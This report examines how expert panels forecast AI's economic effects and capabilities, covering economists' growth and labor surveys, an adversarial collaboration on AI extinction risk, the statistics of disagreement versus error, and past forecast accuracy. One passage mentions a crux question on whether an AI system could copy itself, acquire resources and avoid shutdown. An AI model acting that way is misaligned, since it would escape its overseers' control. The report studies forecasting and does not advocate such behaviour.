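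Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects growth like that of the United States after the Second World War. That would still make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. The median economist forecasts labor force participation in 2050 of 59.2% after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, a difference of about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million and caution that it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

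### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that experts who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the AI. In this view, a skeptic and an enthusiast would forecast similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Four invented forecasters show why overall forecasts can't settle the matter:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth without it | Growth with it | Overall forecast |
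|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| C | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| D | 20% | 2% | 7% | 3.0% |

A and B disagree only about AI, so they would give the same forecast if they knew that progress would be rapid. C and D disagree only about the economy, and knowing this would widen the gap between their forecasts from 0.8 to 4 points. The two pairs look the same in the last column.

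Karger and colleagues found that real economists are more like C and D. They extended the variance split from the previous section so that it also separates the scenarios. These are the two parts of the disagreement among economists, as shares of the total variance, most of which is individual uncertainty:

| Economists' forecast | Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | Disagreement that remains when progress is fixed |
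|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Growth, 2050 | 0.3% | 19.4% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 0.2% | 39.7% |

By this measure, beliefs about AI progress account for 2% or less of the disagreement about growth and jobs. In the raw forecasts for 2030, a quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to expected growth, so a 13-point difference in that probability changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. But when all the economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

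The split probably understates how much of the disagreement comes from AI. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge slow and moderate progress into one category. But the economists disagreed most about whether progress would be slow or moderate. The middle half put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%, and the split counts the effect of this disagreement as disagreement about the economy. The effect is modest, at least for 2030. Median growth is 2.0% after slow progress and 2.6% after moderate progress, so a 43-point difference in that probability changes the forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. Counting this effect as disagreement about AI would raise AI's share of the disagreement about growth in 2030 from 2% to roughly an eighth.

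The 2050 figures have a bigger problem because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who both suppose rapid progress until then may expect very different things from AI over the following twenty years, and the split counts that difference, too, as disagreement about the economy. This may partly explain why the economists disagree so much more about participation in 2050 than in 2030, though they also have more room to disagree about retirement, immigration and policy over that period.

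Karger and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Each scenario combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two people who suppose "rapid progress" may imagine different AI systems. Judging by the written reasons, most of those who departed from the descriptions seem to have assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots. The researchers also note that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham's claim could therefore still be right about the public argument between, say, an economist who expects tiny productivity gains and a theorist who models explosive growth, but it doesn't describe this panel of economists well.

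The result depends partly on how one separates AI from the economy. The scenarios cover what AI can do, so disagreement about how fast businesses adopt it counts as disagreement about the economy. The economists' reasons suggest that they disagree a good deal about adoption. An engineer who counts products that people use as part of "AI progress" would classify that as disagreement about AI.

As expected, economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average chance tended to forecast slightly higher growth and lower participation, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of the other economists. LEAP's panelists, who answered similar questions in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants had, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

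Economists and the public make similar forecasts of growth and participation, but they differ far more on policy. Karger and colleagues asked about a federal program that would guarantee a job to any adult who wants one, and 57.1% of the public supported it, compared with 13.7% of economists. Different values may explain part of this gap, and so may different beliefs about how well such a program would work.

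### Who took part

Comparing the two studies also gives a rough idea of how much forecasts depend on who answers. For 2030, the median economist in the 2026 study expected AI to use 4% of US electricity and generative AI to assist 10.1% of work hours, while LEAP's median expert expected 7% and 18%. Baselines don't explain the gap, since the economists' baseline was about the same as LEAP's for electricity and higher for work hours.

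Profession seems unlikely to explain the difference, because forecasts vary little among the communities within LEAP. Many of LEAP's economists work on AI, whereas most of those in the 2026 study work on growth and technological change in general, and people who specialize in AI may expect more of it. Unlike LEAP's panel, participants in the 2026 study spent hours on growth and employment with decades of slow-moving historical data on the screen, which Karger and colleagues suspect may have anchored their forecasts. Only an experiment that gave both panels the same survey could separate these explanations.

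### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters debated for four months without changing each other's views much, according to the organizers' paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). If they had disagreed mainly because they had different information, discussion should have brought them closer together. Critics replied that the superforecasters had been busy with a dozen other questions and had never properly encountered the case for worrying about AI.

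The Forecasting Research Institute tested this objection in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organizers expected to answer above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The skeptics read essays on AI risk, most questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and members of the two groups met in about 35 moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

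The forecasts for an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, hardly converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | Five up, four down, one corrected a typing error |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Six down, none up |

The discussions contributed little even to the small movement in forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to the new technology. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The study had 22 participants, all recruited because they disagreed, so it can't show how typical this is. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the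 adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organizers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

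Simple arithmetic explains why good cruxes are hard to find. Suppose that both people give the event the same probability, *c*, and that the concerned person's risk estimate always stays the higher of the two. Each person's present estimate is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by *c* and 1 − *c*. The gap between them obeys the same rule:

gap now = *c* × gap after a yes + (1 − *c*) × gap after a no

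If one answer would narrow the gap, the other must widen it, and the expected gap stays the same. A crux can be expected to bring people together only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. Here is an invented case:

| Person | Chance that METR finds the ability | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1% |

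The gap between the concerned person and the skeptic is now 24 points. It would shrink to 9.6 points if METR found nothing, but a positive finding would widen it to 28.6, because the concerned person's worry would increase more than the skeptic's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly argues that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

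The two groups made similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Their views of the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, although the groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

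Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to habits of thought unrelated to AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they could be making an exception for an idea they favor. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. The institute lists this as a question for future research.

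For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because forecasters would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Forecasters who wanted to agree with their colleagues would give the same answers. In either case, members of the same circle don't form their opinions separately, so a panel that recruits heavily from one circle contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests.

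## What spread can and cannot say about the panel's error

The spread of a panel's answers measures how much its members disagree. Readers often use it to estimate the panel's error, which is how far the answers are from the truth and can't be known until the question resolves. Whether this works depends on how much of the error the panelists share.

### Common and personal error

Each panelist's error has two parts:

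forecast − outcome = common error + personal error

Common error is the average error of all the experts the organizers could have asked. Personal error is the rest of each expert's error, so it averages zero across those experts. A misleading baseline on the survey page, such as the 2.0% for work hours in LEAP's third wave, can cause common error by pushing everyone the same way. Misplacing a decimal point causes personal error.

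When the organizers average the answers, the personal errors largely cancel out and the common error stays. Suppose that personal errors on the question about self-driving taxis are typically 20 percentage points and independent of one another. The table shows the typical error of the panel's average for two sizes of common error. ("Typical" means the square root of the average squared error.)

| People asked | Error of the average if common error is typically 10 points | Error of the average if common error is typically 30 points |
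|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 31.6 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 10.1 | 30.0 |

The answers would have the same spread in both cases, a standard deviation of about 20 points, because subtracting one person's forecast from another's removes the part they share. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which column applies.

Correlation gives another way to describe the problem. Let *σ*² be the variance of one person's error, *ρ* the share of it that is common and *N* the number of people. Then

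variance of the average's error = *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*

As *N* grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the error variance approaches *ρσ*², the same as for the average of 1/*ρ* independent forecasters. In the 10-point case *ρ* is 100/500, or 0.2, so a panel of any size is no more accurate than five independent forecasters. In the 30-point case the equivalent number is less than one and a half.

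Professional forecasters have several reasons to make the same errors. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, point out that economists rely partly on the same public information and techniques, and that many may not want to differ much from the prevailing view. This is probably also true of people who forecast AI.

### The error of the average

An exact identity connects the spread to the error once the outcome is known. It needs no assumptions about why people are wrong. Let *x*ᵢ be the forecasts, *x̄* their average and *y* the outcome. Each person's error is

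*x*ᵢ − *y* = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) + (*x̄* − *y*)

Squaring gives

(*x*ᵢ − *y*)² = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² + (*x̄* − *y*)² + 2(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x̄* − *y*)

Now average over the forecasters. The last term vanishes because *x̄* − *y* is the same for everyone and the distances *x*ᵢ − *x̄* average zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(*x̄* − *y*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. Here is the calculation for three forecasts of the ride-hailing share and two possible outcomes:

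| Forecaster | Forecast | Squared distance from the average | Squared error if the outcome is 20 | Squared error if the outcome is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 144 | 144 | 1,764 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| C | 32 | 144 | 144 | 324 |
| Average | 20 | 96 | 96 | 996 |

The squared error of a panel's average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the forecasts average 20 and have a variance of 96. If the outcome is 20, the squared error of the average is 96 − 96 = 0. If the outcome is 50, it is 996 − 96 = 900, so the average is wrong by 30 points. The variance is the same in both cases, and it is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can calculate on the day of the survey.

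The panelists' average squared error equals the variance of their forecasts plus the squared error of their average forecast, so it is never smaller than the variance. Spread therefore sets a minimum for how wrong individual panelists will be on average. A quarter of LEAP's experts forecast a 2030 share of 10% or less, and another quarter forecast 40% or more. No outcome is less than 15 points from both 10% and 40%, so at least a quarter of the experts will be wrong by 15 points or more. But spread sets no maximum for the error of the average forecast.

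More disagreement does not by itself make a panel more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the variance. Suppose A and C move to 2 and 38 and the outcome is 50. The variance rises by 120, from 96 to 216, but the average squared error also rises by 120, from 996 to 1,116, so the average forecast is still wrong by 30 points. A more varied panel is more accurate only if its new members know something that moves the average closer to the outcome.

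The average is also more accurate than a typical panelist, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one. If the outcome is 50, C's forecast is off by 18 points and the average is off by 30.

### When disagreement is a good sign

Suppose the public evidence points to a self-driving share of 20%, and three experts each know one more fact. The first knows of a law that will add 12 points, the second knows of a supply problem that will subtract 12, and the third knows something that won't affect the share. They answer 32%, 8% and 20%. They disagree because they have different information, and their average of 20% combines it correctly. Someone who knew all three facts could be more confident in that number than any of the experts.

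The average can also be too cautious, as in the earlier example of the two clues. If three experts start from 20 and each knows a different fact that raises the forecast by 6 points, they all answer 26, but the best forecast is 38. If they had instead all read the same report, which raises the forecast by 6 points, they would still all answer 26, and that would be the best forecast. The answers have no spread in either case, so only the written reasons could show which case it is.

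When experts have the same evidence, their disagreement can come from different models of how a technology spreads. One expert may look at Waymo's published figures and assume that the company will keep adding a fixed number of cars a month, while another assumes that the fleet will keep doubling. The average of their forecasts is a reasonable hedge, but it may describe a future that neither expects. Only events that the two models predict differently can narrow the gap, so asking more people who hold the same two views won't help.

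Forecasters can agree more as they know less. Suppose a quantity tends to return to a long-run average of 20 and closes half of any gap each year. Two forecasters last saw it at 36, one a year ago and the other two years ago, so their best forecasts for today are 28 and 24. If neither gets any news for another two years, their best forecasts for that date will be 22 and 21. Their forecasts will be closer together, but each forecaster will have more reason to be unsure, because more could have happened since they last looked. The theoretical paper *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes this as a stale-consensus effect and concludes that disagreement can understate uncertainty just when the underlying information is old.

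### Median, mean, quantiles and probabilities

An analyst can combine a panel's central forecasts by taking the mean or the median, and its full distributions by averaging quantiles or probabilities. None of these methods removes common error. If a shared error raises every panelist's forecast by 10 points, the combined forecast also rises by 10 points under any of them. The methods differ only in how they handle personal differences between panelists.

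On any single question, the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. If the outcome is above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far off. If the outcome is below the median, the same is true of everyone at or above it. This doesn't always hold for the mean, because one extreme answer can move it a long way. But the median can discard valuable information. If four people answer 10 and a fifth, who has heard about a new law, correctly answers 60, the median is 10 and the mean is 20.

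Suppose that A, B and C each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier split of the variance. Averaging their probabilities gives the pooled standard deviation of 15.5 points found there. Averaging their quantiles gives 12 points, which leaves out the disagreement between them. The chance of a share above 50% is 2.4% with averaged probabilities and 0.6% with averaged quantiles.

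Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that the two methods always give the same mean. Averaging quantiles gives the narrower distribution, and they found that it worked better for forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found that it often performed poorly in 49 studies of expert judgment. Averaged quantiles gave the narrowest distributions, and a statistical test at the 5% level rejected their accuracy in 28 of the studies. The two results are compatible if the economists' own ranges were wide enough and those of many experts in Cooke's studies were too narrow, since averaging quantiles doesn't widen them.

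Past accuracy is the best basis for choosing between the methods, but it isn't always available. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on infectious disease forecasts, recommends that analysts without such evidence decide what the disagreement represents. If it resembles sampling error, they can average quantiles, which lets the disagreement cancel out. If it reflects real uncertainty about how the world works, they should average probabilities, which preserves it. LEAP's conditional questions need this kind of reasoning because they can resolve only in part. Disagreement between rival models of AI's progress doesn't look much like sampling error, which supports the organizers' choice to average probabilities.

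### What economic forecasters' records show

The longest record that bears on these questions comes from economics. In 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. Panelists give a single forecast for quantities such as inflation, and for some quantities they also divide a total probability of 100% among a set of ranges. Researchers can therefore compare the panelists' disagreement with their stated uncertainty, and compare both with the errors in their forecasts.

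Zarnowitz and Lambros did this for forecasts of the years 1969 to 1981, using 80 people who had each answered at least 12 surveys. These are their results for inflation, in percentage points. The last column combines the average and the variability of the group's errors:

| Quarters left in the forecast year | Disagreement | Average forecaster's stated uncertainty | Typical error of the group's average (approximate) |
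|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.8 |

Disagreement and stated uncertainty are both measured as standard deviations, and at the longest horizon the group's average typically missed by more than twice either one. Most of the errors were in the same direction. The average forecast was 1.2 points too low, in a period when inflation repeatedly rose faster than economists expected. These figures cover only about a dozen years, so a few bad years can strongly affect them, but they show how large the error forecasters share can be compared with the spread.

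Disagreement was also a poor guide to how unsure the forecasters felt. In several comparisons, Zarnowitz and Lambros found no detectable relationship between disagreement and stated uncertainty. In the others, a one-point increase in disagreement went with an increase of only 0.1 to 0.2 points in stated uncertainty. They suggest that when the future is unusually uncertain, people may keep their forecasts closer together for fear of making a mistake that others don't make.

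Later studies mostly confirm this, according to a review by Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*. Giordani and Söderlind extended the American data in 2003 and found a clear positive relationship, but critics objected to how they fitted bell curves to forecasts that used only two ranges. In 2010 Rich and Tracy found a very weak relationship in the same survey. Studies of the European Central Bank's survey, which began in 1999, found little support for using disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. So did a 2008 study of the Bank of England's survey. The same researchers found a strong correlation when they added data from the global financial crisis, but it came mostly from the start of the crisis. In 2010 Lahiri and Sheng proposed that the relationship is weaker in volatile periods than in calm ones, and found some support for this in the American data, so disagreement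 may be least informative when people most want to know how uncertain things are.

One reason may be that individual uncertainty and disagreement behave differently over time. In the European survey, uncertainty depends largely on the forecaster, as some habitually give wide ranges and others narrow ones. Rich and Tracy (2018) had already documented this pattern in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*. Disagreement, by contrast, rises and falls with events.

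Stated uncertainty doesn't reliably match later errors either. Clements and colleagues describe research that found forecasters in the American survey were underconfident at horizons of up to a year and overconfident about the following year. Central banks' inflation forecasts tended to follow the same pattern. LEAP asks about 2030 and 2040, far beyond the horizons in these studies. If the pattern continues, the panelists' ranges for those years are too narrow.

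### "Experts disagree, so nobody knows"

When panelists disagree, many of them will be wrong, but the panel as a whole may still know a lot. Zarnowitz and Lambros report that simple averages of economic forecasts have been more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasters who contributed to them, which they take as evidence that the forecasters had a good deal of independent information. People who disagree about the size of a change may agree that it will be large. For example, three quarters of LEAP's experts expected autonomous vehicles to have at least 10% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from a baseline of 0.27%.

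Perhaps somebody on the panel does know, but the economic surveys give limited help in finding that person. Clements and colleagues cite a study that found little evidence that some American forecasters were notably better than others, after the researchers excluded a group who did badly. A study of European forecasters did find lasting differences, but some people did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. Choosing the right expert in advance would require knowing which kind of period is coming.

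### "Experts agree, so it is settled"

The Philadelphia Fed's *Faster Pace of Economic Rebound with Stronger Labor Markets* (May 2021) reported forecasts from 36 economists. Their median forecast for that year's core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.3%. Their averaged probabilities, which reflect both their disagreement and their individual uncertainty, gave a 79% chance that it would be between 1.5% and 2.9% and only a 0.48% chance that it would be 4% or more. Core inflation turned out to be 4.5%. Furman (2022) called the episode a collective failure to take economic models seriously enough.

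Comparing panels didn't help. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) describes three sets of forecasts that professionals made for 2022 in the last quarter of 2021:

| Group | Median forecast of core inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed's panel | 2.3% |
| Banks and dealers that trade with the Federal Reserve | 2.5% |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 2.7% |
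| Outcome | 4.7% |

The three medians were within 0.4 points of one another, but the closest missed by 2 points. The Chicago Fed suggests that policymakers and private forecasters tend to agree because they use similar economic frameworks. Something similar may apply to LEAP's experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts are often statistically indistinguishable. Both groups read the same background page, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between groups working separately.

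Ordinary households predicted inflation better than professionals did during the pandemic. Their expectations rose as soon as it began, while the professionals' fell. But households had been less accurate before the pandemic, and because they usually expect more inflation than professionals do, they were likely to look accurate when inflation was high. Comparing a panel with a group that has different habits can reveal an error the panel's members share, but it is hard to know beforehand which group to believe.

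The problem also occurred outside the United States. Koch and Noureldin (2024), in *How we missed the inflation surge*, examined the International Monetary Fund's inflation forecasts for a large group of countries from early 2021 to autumn 2022. They found that the forecasts' bias grew worse before it subsided, and that forecasters revised their numbers too slowly as news came in.

Some common error comes from bad luck rather than bad judgment. The Chicago Fed notes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have spoiled forecasts that were well founded when economists made them. A regulator's sudden ban on self-driving cars could do the same to the LEAP panel's forecasts.

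### "The truth lies within the range"

How often the truth falls within the middle half of a panel's forecasts depends on how large the common error is compared with the spread. Suppose that the panel is large, that its forecasts follow a bell curve, and that the common error also follows one, with an average of zero. The chances are then as follows:

| Typical common error compared with the standard deviation of the forecasts | Chance that the truth is within the middle half |
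|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half as large | 82% |
| Equally large | 50% |
| Twice as large | 26% |
| 2.6 times as large | 21% |

The last row uses the ratio for inflation forecasts at the longest horizon in the 1969–81 data. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the errors in those forecasts didn't average zero. For LEAP's range of 10% to 40%, nobody knows which row applies.

How much averaging helps also depends on the outcome, because errors can cancel only when some forecasts are too high and others are too low. If the outcome is 20, the forecasts of 8, 20 and 32 miss by an average of 8 points, but their mean is exactly right. If it is 50, they miss by an average of 30 points, and so does their mean.

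Past errors are a more direct guide than spread to the error panelists share, because past errors include it. Clements and colleagues describe a test that built a simple benchmark from the past errors of the American panel's median forecast, ignoring current conditions. The panelists' own probability forecasts were generally no more informative than this benchmark. LEAP can't build such a benchmark for its five-year forecasts until its questions about 2030 resolve. Even then, all the errors will come from the same five years, and a single surprise about AI could have pushed most of them in the same direction.

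## How panel forecasts have compared with what happened

Most of LEAP's questions concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, so the panel has hardly any track record yet. Outcomes are known for a few older contests and some forecasts for the end of 2025. In these, forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but their record on revenue, use and public opinion is more mixed.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

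In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned skilled forecasters at the company Hypermind to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. Two were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested how well AI recognizes actions in videos and classifies images altered to fool it.

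When the forecasts were made, the best model scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 52% by mid-2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. A Google model scored 50.3% in mid-2022, about three years earlier than forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that the first year's results lay in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, which means that the forecasters were overconfident and their estimates were too low. Steinhardt and other experts had also underestimated progress. Progress was slower than forecast only on the benchmark of tampered images.

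The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, as the first year of Steinhardt's contest was ending. Its participants still expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened on MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

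| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But better language models raise all these scores together, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

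The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' because the experts expected faster progress. They also expected faster progress in green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

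Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

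The tournament's organizers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, but accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of extinction risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

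### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the best scores a year later:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
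| Cybench | Computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

RE-Bench scores are scaled so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The near-perfect forecast may be partly luck, because the result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which the survey's figures implied was the highest possible average. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

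The respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was also nearly exact. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that highly capable machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their expectation of fast progress doesn't fully explain their accuracy. Those who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

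The survey also asked about the world outside benchmarks:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy from low to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
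| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for persuasion from medium to high | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three risk questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier loss of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions can't show much about skill, and each depended on a company's judgment of its own models. On the weapons question, which the forecasts missed, a model could reach the "high" level either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that novel threats would be hard for AI, but a model could qualify by meeting the other condition alone.

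The revenue forecast was too low by $14.4 billion, partly because the baseline was out of date. The survey page showed OpenAI's revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year it was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the number on the page. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the baseline accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from growth of almost 4.8-fold in a year, which few people had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third among the 421, forecast about $17 billion.

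### Fifteen hard programming problems

LEAP's clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* (2025) reports that when researchers from eight universities released the benchmark in June 2025, the leading models, without outside tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

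In Wave 4, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the organizers asked experts to forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, matching the median forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that newer sets may be harder, but that the question will resolve at 33% or more.

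The percentages look more precise than they are because the set contained only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one. Counted in problems, the median expert expected the record to rise from one to about two in 2026 and to five by 2030. GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that the four earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than their combined total.

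Chance matters a lot with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten such models each tried once, independently, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 40%. LEAP's question asks for the best score, so a lucky result counts. It is therefore weaker evidence that the experts misjudged AI's programming ability, but they could have allowed for luck in their forecasts.

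A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious and expected a best score of at least 60% by 2030. It isn't yet clear from the result whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

### What the Millennium Prize forecasts got wrong

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these central forecasts:

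| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | Not given in the summary |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

The extremes for 2040 were further apart still. A tenth of the experts gave 95% or more, and another tenth gave 10% or less.

Within 15 months there were two candidate solutions. One was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The other was OpenAI's solution, announced in September, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI constructed a case in which smoothness breaks down while an outside force acts on the fluid. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute described that problem as "apparently" settled three days after the announcement, but it still labels both problems "active". OpenAI has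 also announced an AI-generated construction that covers half of the Yang–Mills problem. The other half remains open.

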